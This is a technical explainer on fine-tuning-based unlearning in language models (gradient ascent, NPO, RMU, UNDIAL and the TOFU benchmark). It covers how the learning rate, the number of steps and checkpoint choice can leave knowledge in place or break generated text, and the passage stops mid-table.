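# Learning rate, training length and checkpoint selection in language model unlearning, and the breakdown of generated text

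## What an unlearning run is and how its text breaks down

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. For language models, these examples usually contain private information, copyrighted text or hazardous knowledge. Retraining the model without them would work, but it is too expensive for a large model. Researchers mostly fine-tune the finished model instead, training it a little further to make it worse at one thing. This takes little compute, but it is easy to overdo. If the updates are too large or go on for too long, the model no longer reveals the unwanted content because it can no longer write coherent sentences.

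An unlearning run starts from a forget set of examples, which holds content the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds content it should keep. Many methods train on both at once. The training program draws a small group of examples, called a batch, and computes a loss, a single number that is low when the model behaves as intended. It then works out which way to move each of the model's weights to lower the loss, and moves them all a little. Each update is called a step, and the learning rate scales its size. An epoch is one pass through the whole forget set. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A single run can therefore produce a series of models, from hardly changed to badly damaged, and someone has to choose among them.

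The standard of comparison for an unlearned model is a model retrained without the forget set. When asked about a person absent from its training data, the retrained model tends to give a fluent but wrong answer, and a well-unlearned model should do the same. A model that ends up further from the forget set than the retrained model has over-unlearned.

### The losses

Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. Let $D_f$ be the forget set, $D_r$ the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over the examples in a set. Ordinary training minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which makes the right answer more likely. Gradient ascent turns the sign around on the forget set and minimizes

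$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

The idea is to run the original training backwards. But the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so this loss has no minimum. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that the model can always reduce the loss further, either by lowering the raw score of the correct token (a word or a piece of one) or by raising the scores of other tokens. The loss does not indicate when the content is gone.

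Gradient difference, often shortened to GradDiff, adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{GD}(\theta) = \gamma\, L_{GA}(\theta) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right].$$

The weights $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set the balance between forgetting and retention. The second term counteracts the damage, but the first term is still unbounded.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, replaced that first term. Their loss, NPO, compares the current model with the model as it stood before unlearning, written $\pi_{ref}$:

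$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

At the start the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1 and the loss is $(2/\beta)\log 2$. As the answer becomes less likely, the ratio and the loss both shrink towards zero, and the loss cannot go below zero. An example therefore affects the updates less once the model has largely stopped assigning probability to its answer, and the model drifts more slowly than under gradient ascent. The constant $\beta$, called the inverse temperature, controls how soon this effect weakens. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. In practice most runs add the same retain term as gradient difference.

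Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the model's internal activations instead of its answers. It pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and keeps those for retain-set text near their original values.

### TOFU and its step counts

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from one benchmark, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls the de facto testbed for language model unlearning. Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 pairs in all. Because these authors are fictional, they cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training data. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then use an unlearning method to try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them. The retrained model for each task is the same base model, fine-tuned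 only on the remaining authors. Producing it takes little compute in TOFU, but such a model is usually unavailable outside a benchmark.

Papers tend to give the length of a run in epochs, which hides how short some runs are. Maini and colleagues trained for five epochs and Zhang and colleagues for ten, both with batches of 32 pairs.

| Task | Authors to forget | Pairs in the forget set | Batches per epoch | Steps in 5 epochs | Steps in 10 epochs |
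|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 1.25 | about 6 | about 12 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 6.25 | about 31 | about 62 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 12.5 | about 62 | 125 |

The retain set does not lengthen the epoch, since the program draws at most one retain example for each forget example. On the smallest task, the number of steps depends on how the program handles the last, partly filled batch. Forty pairs fill one batch and leave eight over, so ten epochs take 10 steps if the program drops the remainder and 20 if it gives the remainder its own step. Ten epochs also take ten times as many steps on the 10% task as on the 1% task, so a number of epochs that is safe on one task may not be safe on another.

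### The measures

*Answer probability* is the probability of the correct answer given the question, corrected for length: $P(a|q)^{1/|a|}$, where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. A 20-token answer whose every token has probability 0.9 scores 0.9 with the correction and 0.12 without it.

*ROUGE* compares the model's answer with the correct one. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, which is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order.

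*Extraction strength* measures how much of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. In *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) define it as one minus the length of the shortest opening that is enough, as a fraction of the answer's length. If 4 tokens of a 40-token answer are enough, extraction strength is 0.9. They tested twelve measures of forgetting on models whose training data they knew, and extraction strength was the most reliable overall.

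Lower scores on all three metrics mean the model has forgotten more, but the target is the retrained model's score, which is above zero. In *Cascade* (2026), a model that had learned the forget set scores 0.98 on probability, 0.94 on ROUGE and 0.94 on extraction strength, while the retrained model scores 0.10, 0.37 and 0.11. The retrained model's ROUGE score is relatively high because a wrong answer shares many words with the right one. Maini and colleagues saw the same with Llama-2-7B, which scored 0.36 on TOFU's answers before it was trained on any of them.

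*Forget quality*, TOFU's own forget score, builds on this comparison with the retrained model. Its raw material is the truth ratio. For each forget-set question, GPT-4 paraphrased the correct answer and wrote five wrong answers on the same template ("Romance" where the truth is "Historical Fiction", for instance). The truth ratio is the average length-corrected probability of the wrong answers divided by that of the paraphrase:

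$$R_{truth} = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat{a}_i|q)^{1/|\hat{a}_i|}}{P(\tilde{a}|q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}},$$

with $\hat{a}_i$ for the wrong answers and $\tilde{a}$ for the paraphrase. (Dorna and colleagues use a variant that runs the other way, so that a high value means the model still knows the answer.) A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then compares the spread of truth ratios in the unlearned model with the spread in the retrained one, and forget quality is the p-value of that test. A tiny p-value means that the two models are easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. An over-unlearned model is also easy to tell from the retrained one, so forget quality can rise during a run and then fall again.

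*Model utility* is TOFU's score for what the model should retain after unlearning. It combines probability, ROUGE and a rescaled truth ratio on three sets of questions: the invented authors in the retain set, real authors, and facts about the world. The score is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so a single low value reduces it sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

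The last two measures deal with the quality of the writing. *Perplexity* measures how poorly a reference model predicts a text, and fluent text usually scores low. A well-known flaw is that endless repetition can also score low, because it is easy to predict. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) therefore marked perplexity as not meaningful wherever more than 80% of the output was one repeated character, and also reported diversity, the share of distinct tokens. Dorna and colleagues use a *gibberish classifier*, a small separate model that rates whether the answers to forget-set prompts look like nonsense. This measures forget-set fluency directly, and some composite scores now include it.

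### What broken text looks like

An early case comes from Yao and colleagues, and it is history by now: the model was OPT-1.3B, small and weak by current standards. They fine-tuned it on the first Harry Potter novel and then unlearned the book with gradient ascent, plus a term that kept the model's predictions on other books close to the original. Given a passage from the novel to continue, the unlearned model wrote

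> Harry Harry Harry Harry Harry Harry

and so on to the end of its allotted space. Measured as a leak of copyrighted text this is a perfect result, since the leak rate fell from 15% to 0%. Diversity fell from 0.83 to 0.007. Yet the same model continued passages from other novels in grammatical sentences, and its quality score on them hardly moved (−4.78, against −4.91 before). The damage sat almost entirely on the forget-set side.

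Without the protective term, the nonsense spreads to unrelated prompts, which is called collapse. When Yao and colleagues used gradient ascent alone to remove harmful answers, the model produced nonsense on both harmful prompts and ordinary factual questions after about 1,000 batches. Newer models are no safer from collapse. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that plain gradient ascent destroyed the general usefulness of Llama-3 models within tens of steps.

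Part of the reason is that gradient ascent lowers the probability of the whole answer, including its grammar. In "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words hold the fact to forget. The rest is a name from the question and ordinary English. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) defines forgetting as a low probability on the factual tokens. It counts text as fluent if the loss on the function tokens, which carry grammar and structure, rises by no more than a small tolerance.

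The form of the breakdown depends on the method. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports how models that had unlearned the Challenger space shuttle disaster answered ten harmless questions that merely contained the word "Challenger". The RMU model produced gibberish on all ten but gave plausible-looking answers when the word was in lower case, so a test with only lower-case prompts would have missed the breakdown. The GradDiff model's answers were repetitive or incoherent with either spelling. The NPO model rarely produced gibberish, but in two cases it brought up the disaster unasked.

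Whether nonsense output counts as failure depends on the purpose of the run. Yao and colleagues regard it as an acceptable reply to a harmful prompt, and as the best possible result from a method that uses only examples of what to avoid. Zhang and colleagues grant that it may be tolerable if the only aim is to block unwanted text. But it does not meet the stricter aim of matching a model retrained without the data, which would answer in normal sentences. The stricter aim seems right for deletion requests, since their purpose is to obtain a model without the data.

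TOFU's two headline scores can miss this kind of damage. Model utility uses nine numbers measured on the retain set, real authors and world facts, so a model that answers every forget-set question with one repeated word, and everything else properly, keeps its full utility. Forget quality does use the forget-set questions, but it measures only the probability the model assigns to answers that GPT-4 wrote in advance, not the text the model generates. ROUGE on the forget set does use the generated text, but it scores gibberish as better forgetting than a fluent wrong answer, since gibberish shares fewer words with the correct answer. Detecting the damage requires reading the forget-set answers or running a gibberish classifier over them.

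## How step size and number of steps push a model past forgetting

Ordinary training slows down by itself as the model improves. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has logit $z$ and probability $p$, then

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p.$$

Ordinary training raises $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives a token, and its push shrinks as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent uses the same derivative with the opposite sign, so its push grows as $p$ falls. The push is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5, and 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001. A run therefore starts slowly and pushes hardest on text the model has already forgotten. When Yin and colleagues traced one such collapse in a 1B Llama model that had already been through unlearning, the loss on the retain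 set rose into the hundreds within about ten steps.

A loss can be designed to stop changing the model once it reaches a target. *BLADE* (2026) uses $\max(0, \tau \log V - H)$, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $H$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability. Once $H$ reaches the chosen fraction $\tau$ of its maximum, the gradient is exactly zero. This prevents the loss from raising entropy indefinitely, but the model can still produce nonsense. If $\tau$ were one half and the vocabulary held 128,000 tokens, the target entropy would equal that of an even choice among about 360 tokens, far more than ordinary prose leaves open.

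### The NPO weight

NPO has no such cut-off, but its gradient does shrink. Write $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{ref}(y|x)$ for the ratio in the NPO loss. Since $\nabla_\theta r^\beta = \beta r^\beta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, differentiating the loss for one example gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, \frac{2}{\beta}\log(1+r^\beta) = \underbrace{\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}}_{W}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x).$$

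The last factor is the gradient of gradient ascent. NPO multiplies it by the weight $W$, which equals 1 at the start and tends to zero with the answer's probability. How soon it does so depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Answer's probability relative to the start ($r$) | $W$ at $\beta=1$ | $W$ at $\beta=0.5$ | $W$ at $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
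| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| $10^{-10}$ | $2\times10^{-10}$ | 0.00002 | 0.18 |

The ratio is computed over the whole answer, so every token in the answer gets the same weight. Yin and colleagues point out that once any content token has become very unlikely, the gradient collapses for all the tokens, including the easy ones. This helps fluency. Suppose "Historical" and "Fiction" each fall from near certainty to 1% while the other tokens in the sentence about Carmen Montenegro keep their probabilities. Then $r$ is 0.0001, and at $\beta=1$ NPO almost stops lowering the probability of the sentence's grammatical words. At $\beta=0.1$, more than half of the original gradient weight remains.

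The shared weight can also approach zero too early. If the probability of each token in a 40-token answer falls from nearly 1 to 0.8, $r$ is again about 0.0001, although the model still ranks every correct token first.

### The divergence theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove how much the weight matters in a simple case. Their model is a logistic classifier, which computes a weighted sum of input features and turns it into the probability of a yes. It unlearns $n$ examples by plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. Their Theorem 2 assumes that

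- there are at least as many features as examples, and the inputs are linearly independent;
- the lengths of the inputs lie between two positive bounds, and the starting weights are bounded as well;
- the inputs are nearly orthogonal, with no inner product between two of them above $C_0/n$ in size;
- for NPO, $\eta$ is at most 1.

Let $d_t$ be the distance from the start after $t$ steps, measured as the combined change in the logits of the forget examples (the square root of the summed squares). For gradient ascent

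$$C_1\,\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; d_t \;\le\; C_2\,\frac{\eta t}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and for NPO, with different constants,

$$C_1\sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(C_2\,\frac{\eta t}{n}+1\right) \;\le\; d_t \;\le\; C_1\sqrt{n}\,\log\!\left(C_3\,\frac{\eta t}{n}+1\right).$$

The constants depend on the bounds, and for NPO on $\beta$, but not on $t$. The distance grows in proportion to learning rate times steps under gradient ascent, and with the logarithm of that product under NPO. Both lower bounds go to infinity, so under the theorem NPO also diverges, but much more slowly.

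A single example with one feature shows the sizes involved. Suppose the model was nearly certain of an answer before unlearning, so the reference probability is about 1. Start the clock when the probability has fallen to one half, which puts the answer's logit $z$ at 0, and let $s$ stand for learning rate times steps. With small steps,

$$\frac{dz}{ds} = -(1-p) \;\text{ for gradient ascent}, \qquad \frac{dz}{ds} = -\frac{2p^\beta}{1+p^\beta}(1-p) \;\text{ for NPO}.$$

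Once $p$ is small, the first equation gives $z \approx -s$. The second becomes $dz/ds \approx -2e^{\beta z}$, with the solution $z \approx -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(2\beta s+1)$. At $s=100$ these formulas put gradient ascent at −100 and NPO at −5.3 for $\beta=1$ and −30.4 for $\beta=0.1$. Solving the full equations changes the figures slightly:

| | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta=1$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
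|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ when the probability reaches 10% | 3.1 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| $s$ when the probability reaches 1% | 5.6 | 57 | 6.3 |
| Logit at $s=100$ | −99 | −5.2 | −28.8 |
| Logit at $s=200$ | −199 | −5.9 | −36.2 |

A logit of −5.2 is a probability of about 0.5%, and −99 is about $10^{-43}$. Doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps. Either change doubles the distance gradient ascent moves, but adds only about 0.7 to NPO's distance at $\beta=1$ and about 7 at $\beta=0.1$.

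The upper half of the table matters more for anyone who has to stop a run. If the retrained model would give the answer a probability somewhere between 10% and 1%, gradient ascent crosses that range while $s$ grows by 2.5. NPO at $\beta=1$ takes 49, which leaves plenty of time to stop. At $\beta=0.1$ it takes 3.0, hardly longer than gradient ascent. With a small $\beta$, the slowdown that the theorem promises mostly arrives after the model has passed the target. (It comes sooner for long answers, whose ratio falls with every token.)

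The limit on $\eta$ also matters because NPO's weight changes only after a step has been taken, so no loss of this kind protects a model against a first step that is too large. For $\beta=1$, a single step with a learning rate of 100 would put NPO at −33, while many small steps with the same product of learning rate and number of steps would leave it at −5.2.

### Shared weights and retain terms

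The theorem assumes that the forget examples are nearly independent and leaves out everything else the model knows. In a transformer, the same weights produce the forgotten fact, the grammar around it and the answers to unrelated questions. The gradient on a logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but the gradient on the weights also depends on how sensitive the logits are to those weights, which the loss does not limit.

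The theorem also assumes that each step uses the whole forget set, whereas real runs draw small batches. *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning* (2026) analyses alternating ascent and descent with the random noise that batches add. If this noise accumulates without limit, the model is certain to leave the minimum it reached in training. A model has to move to forget, so leaving that minimum does not in itself mean collapse. Noise and the overlap between forget and retain data help determine when the model leaves, and learning rate times steps does not capture either.

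A retain term counteracts the forget loss, with mixed results. Yin and colleagues compared fourteen methods on three sizes of Llama-3, all with some form of retain term. They measured how far the correct token was ahead of its strongest rival at the most uncertain position in each forget-set answer. In 41 of 42 cases the unlearned model still favored the correct token more than the retrained model did, so by this measure it had forgotten too little. The exception was gradient difference on the 8B model, which favored the correct token less than the retrained model did and lost its general usefulness, with ROUGE of 0.09 or less on real authors and world facts. This fits the difference between the losses, because under gradient difference the forget push stays at full strength and the run settles only if the retain term can match it.

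*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining ascent on forget data with descent on retain data can move a model away from the retrained model. In logistic regression with correlated forget and retain examples, the starting point lies between the retrained model and the solution that ascent plus descent approaches, for some sizes of the forget set. Every step then increases the distance from the retrained model, and stopping early only limits the harm. The paper's experiments compared small image classifiers with 100 retrained ones, and most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Language models may behave differently, but their forget and retain data are also correlated. TOFU, for example, has the same kinds of questions and similar sentences for all its invented authors.

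### What Adam does to the argument

The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by the learning rate. Most unlearning runs use Adam or its variant AdamW instead; *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) describes Adam as widely adopted for the purpose. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, derive what remains of AdamW without its running averages and weight decay:

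$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t).$$

Every weight moves by exactly $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient $g_t$. This undermines the case for NPO, because $W$ is positive, so multiplying a gradient by it does not change the gradient's sign. In the one-example case, gradient ascent and NPO would take identical steps, and at $s=100$ both would be at −100.

Real Adam is less extreme. With its usual settings, it averages its estimate of gradient size over about 1,000 steps, while the longest standard TOFU run has only 125. The large gradients from early in the run therefore stay in the divisor, so a gradient that shrinks later still produces smaller steps. The weight also varies between answers within a batch, which shifts the update towards answers the model still knows. When the run includes a retain term, the retain gradient makes up a growing share of the total as the forget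 gradient shrinks. NPO thus keeps part of its advantage under Adam, but the logarithm in the theorem no longer describes it reliably.

Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW is insensitive to the scale of the loss, so changing the weights on the loss terms does not change the effective learning rate. Halving $\gamma$ in gradient difference changes the balance with the retain term, but it has almost no effect in a run without that term.

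The learning rate times the number of steps limits how far each weight can move. Under the sign rule, a run of 62 steps at a constant rate of $10^{-5}$ can move no weight by more than about 0.0006, whichever loss it uses. The movement also adds up across runs. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) studies models that receive one deletion request after another. With Adam at a constant learning rate, most of the methods it compares easily over-unlearned on the second or third request, so the experiments halved the rate after each one. For three requests with the same number of steps, halving cuts the total of learning rate times steps from 3 times the first request's value to 1.75 times.

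The optimizer can matter as much as the loss. Choi and colleagues unlearned 5% of TOFU's authors from a 1B Llama model that had a utility score of 0.61. With AdamW, utility fell to 0.48 under both NPO and gradient difference. With three optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole, NPO kept utility at 0.56. On the 10% task, the choice of loss mattered under AdamW, where utility was 0.59 with NPO and 0.45 with gradient difference.

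### Testing the account on a real model

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, offer a way to watch these forces during a run. Let $R(D)$ be the ordinary prediction loss on some data $D$, and $L_u$ the unlearning loss. Their gradient effect is the dot product

$$e = \nabla_\theta R(D)^\top\, \nabla_\theta L_u.$$

A small step of plain gradient descent on $L_u$ changes $R(D)$ by about $-\eta e$, so the loss on $D$ rises when the effect $e$ is negative. This rise is intended on the forget set but is damage on other data. They computed both effects for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% task over five epochs, or about 60 steps.

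Under gradient ascent, the effect on the forget set fell from near zero to about −350,000, and the effect on other data also fell, on a similar scale. Most of the damage came between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, the gain in forgetting could still exceed the harm to other data. Around step 30, the inverse of the token probability passed $10^{17}$, which corresponds to a logit near −39. The one-example case predicts this slow start and long fall.

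In $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, the divisor becomes tiny, but $\nabla p$ also contains a factor of $p$, which cancels it and leaves the $1-p$ from above. The forgotten tokens therefore keep their full push, but it is not multiplied by $10^{17}$, as it would be if the inverse probability were to blame, as Wang and colleagues argue. The gradient on the weights did grow, however. For gradient ascent, the effect on the forget set is minus the squared length of the gradient, so an effect of −350,000 means a length of about 590. The real network behaved worse here than the theorem predicts, since the theorem's gradient stays roughly constant. Towards the end of the run, after the harm had been done, the effects shrank again, departing from the theorem in the other direction.

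For NPO at $\beta=1$ and $\beta=2$, the effects were in the tens, and the average weight dropped quickly from 1 to near 0. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave larger effects, closer to those of gradient ascent. These results agree with the account, but the contrast between tens and hundreds of thousands overstates the difference in actual damage. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent with small changes to the model, while the runs used AdamW and capped the length of the gradient at 1, so a gradient of length 590 was scaled down to length 1 before the optimizer used it. It is more telling that under gradient ascent the loss on other data was set to rise about as fast as the loss on the forget set.

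Slower divergence did not keep the model intact. The effect of NPO on other data was small but mostly negative, and small losses accumulate over the steps. Wang and colleagues also tested the finished models, this time with an added term that held predictions on other data near the original ones. On the 5% task, Llama-2-7B scored as follows:

| | Extraction strength, authors to keep | Extraction strength, authors to forget | Model utility |
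|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| NPO with one weight per token | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Gradient ascent weighted by $p^\alpha$ | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

NPO kept most of its utility, so it did not collapse, but it lost most of its word-for-word memory of authors it should have kept. *Unlearners Can Lie* says that NPO, like gradient ascent, causes uncontrolled optimization and severe loss of utility. That is too strong for these results, in which NPO kept a utility of 0.53 and gradient ascent fell to zero, but the paper is right that NPO does not make a long run safe.

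The last two rows support this explanation. Both variants shrink the gradient on each token as that token's own probability falls, and both preserved far more than NPO while forgetting more. Even plain gradient ascent becomes usable when its gradient shrinks this way. However, the per-token version ran with $\beta=4$ and NPO with $\beta=0.5$, so stronger damping may account for part of the gap. NPO still came closest to the retrained model on forget quality.

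## Choosing the learning rate

Benchmarks usually fix the number of epochs, so the learning rate determines how far a run moves the model. Generated text breaks down within a few steps if the rate is too high, while too low a rate leaves the knowledge in place or suppresses it so weakly that a little retraining restores it. In the main experiments of *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), retraining on as little as 10% of the forget set restored the lost performance wherever unlearning had not ruined the model.

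Between these extremes, the change can be gradual. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) removed mathematical skills that a model had acquired through reinforcement learning, using 50-step runs that updated only selected weights. The model solved 45 of the 150 problems in the forget set before unlearning, 41 after a run at $3\times10^{-6}$, 37 at $5\times10^{-6}$ and 28 at $10^{-5}$. On grade-school problems that it was supposed to keep solving, it scored 190 out of 256 at $5\times10^{-6}$ and 182 at $10^{-5}$. Updating all the weights at $5\times10^{-6}$ did much more harm to these other skills, so a learning rate can only be judged together with the set of weights it applies to.

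Choi and colleagues tested a range of learning rates for gradient difference on a 3B model and found the expected failure at each end. Utility fell as the rate rose but could recover slightly at extreme rates. This recovery was misleading, because the model was repeating "I don't know" and the fluency metric barely penalized the repetition. If utility rises slightly at the highest rates tested, it is worth reading the output before going any higher.

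### Five rates, a factor of ten apart

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, published long tables of tuning runs on TOFU. (The paper shares its first author with *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*.) Their scores need some explanation, because they altered each model before measuring it. If $\theta_{ref}$ stands for the weights before unlearning and $\theta$ for the weights after, they tested the mixture

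$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{ref} + \alpha\,\theta$$

and searched for the largest $\alpha$ that kept 90% of the original extraction strength on data outside the forget set (95% for the smaller model, Phi-1.5). They then measured extraction strength on the forget set. A badly damaged model needs so much of the original mixed back in that little forgetting survives. A high score at a high rate therefore points to damage, while a high score at a low rate means that the run hardly changed anything.

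The learning-rate sweep used a method called KL, which is gradient ascent plus a retain term that holds the model's predictions close to the original ones. These are the extraction strengths on the forget set, where lower is better:

| Learning rate | Llama-2-7B, 1% task | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
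| $10^{-7}$ | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 0.23 | – | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

For Llama-2-7B, a rate of $10^{-7}$ left the score unchanged to four decimal places. A rate of $10^{-5}$ was best on all three tasks, and rates ten times higher or lower were much worse. (The 0.94 is higher than the score before unlearning, probably a side effect of the mixing.) Phi-1.5 did best at $10^{-5}$ on the smallest task and at $10^{-6}$ on the two larger ones, as one would expect, since the larger tasks take more steps.

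The table locates the best rate only to within the spacing of the rates tested, and small differences between its results mean little. The mixing also sometimes missed its target. For Llama-2-7B, extraction strength on the data to keep ranged from 0.72 to 0.83, although the intended minimum was about 0.745. Elsewhere in the tables, one NPO setting appears twice for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, with forget scores of 0.50 and 0.61. If these are two runs of the same configuration, a gap of 0.1 between neighboring settings could be chance.

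Other settings mattered as much as the rate. The next table shows what happened to Llama-2-7B on the 5% task when Wang, Han and colleagues changed only the weight on the retain term (with $\beta=0.5$ for NPO):

| Retain weight | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| KL | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
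| NPO | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

At a retain weight of 4, gradient difference looks far better than NPO, but at 50 the order reverses, so a paper that compares losses at one shared weight can get either result. By contrast, changing NPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 at a retain weight of 1 only moved the score between 0.50 and 0.59. Batch size had a large and erratic effect on KL, whose score jumped from 0.06 with batches of 12 to 0.52 with batches of 16. Wang, Han and colleagues call model behavior "quite sensitive to the choices of hyper-parameters", and report that even intensive tuning often failed to restore the performance they wanted on other data. Mixing the model weights after the run gave them smoother control without further training.

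### Better tuning or a better loss

In the same paper, Wang, Han and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent variants with a retain term can compete with newer losses once the balance between the two terms is tuned. Their Llama-2-7B results support this: KL beat NPO on all three tasks (0.05, 0.10 and 0.28, against 0.25, 0.11 and 0.37), and gradient difference beat NPO on two. The Phi-1.5 results give weaker support, since NPO won on the 1% and 10% tasks and tied with KL on the 5% task.

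The competitive scores also depend on the mixing. Before mixing, the KL run on the 5% task cut Llama-2-7B's extraction strength on data to keep from 0.83 to 0.20, while NPO left it at 0.50. Anyone who deploys the tuned model without mixing gets the damaged version. Gradient ascent without a retain term scored essentially zero on both the data to keep and the data to forget, and the authors consider a retain term indispensable.

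Dong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UNDIAL*, argue that the loss itself has to change, because gradient ascent and NPO give the model no target to settle on. Whoever runs them must stop at exactly the right moment. UNDIAL sets a target in advance. It takes the original model's logits, subtracts a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the token to forget, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. If the original probability of that token was $p$, the target is

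$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\gamma}}{p\,e^{-\gamma} + 1 - p}.$$

The gradient on the token's logit is the difference between its current probability and the target $p'$, so it is zero when the model reaches the target. For a token that started at 99%, the target is 93% with $\gamma=2$, 64% with $\gamma=4$, 3% with $\gamma=8$ and about 0.001% with $\gamma=16$.

Dong and colleagues claim that this makes the method resilient to tuning. They tested learning rates of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$ with each of the four strengths just listed, training Llama-2-7B for about 100 steps on the news part of the MUSE benchmark, where the model has to forget BBC articles. All eight runs settled at a stable distance from the benchmark's reference models. Larger values of $\gamma$ left the model further from the reference on material it was meant to keep. In a separate comparison at $10^{-4}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$, gradient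 ascent and NPO both collapsed. NPO changed little at first, then began to forget, and soon afterwards broke down.

This is good evidence of stability over a tenfold range of rates, but the comparison puts NPO at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues follow NPO's developers in using $\beta=0.1$, a low value at which NPO's slowdown comes late, and they appear to have used no retain term. A stable run may also forget little. At $\gamma=2$ it can converge perfectly and still leave a well-memorized token at 93% probability. Convergence doesn't guarantee intact text either. On a small GPT-Neo model, raising $\gamma$ from 3 to 10 cut a measure of extractable text from 0.11 to 0.02, but MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text, fell from 0.67 to 0.45. It was 0.72 before unlearning. UNDIAL removes much of the risk of collapse, but the user still has to tune the unlearning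 strength $\gamma$.

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) ran a more even test in *Learning What to Forget*, giving every method the same kind of automated search. On TOFU, each method got 50 trials on a 1B Llama model, starting from the settings its inventors recommended. Another language model then judged the answers to paraphrased questions. The main score, unlearning quality, is the percentage by which the judge's score fell on the forget set minus the percentage by which it fell on the retain set. RWKU is a benchmark that asks a model to forget real public figures it learned about in pretraining. Weighted gradient ascent, as before, gives each token less weight as its probability falls. The results for three related losses were as follows.

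| Unlearning quality after tuning | TOFU, 10% task, Llama-3.1-8B | RWKU, Phi-3-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22 | 45 |
| NPO | 43 | 9 |
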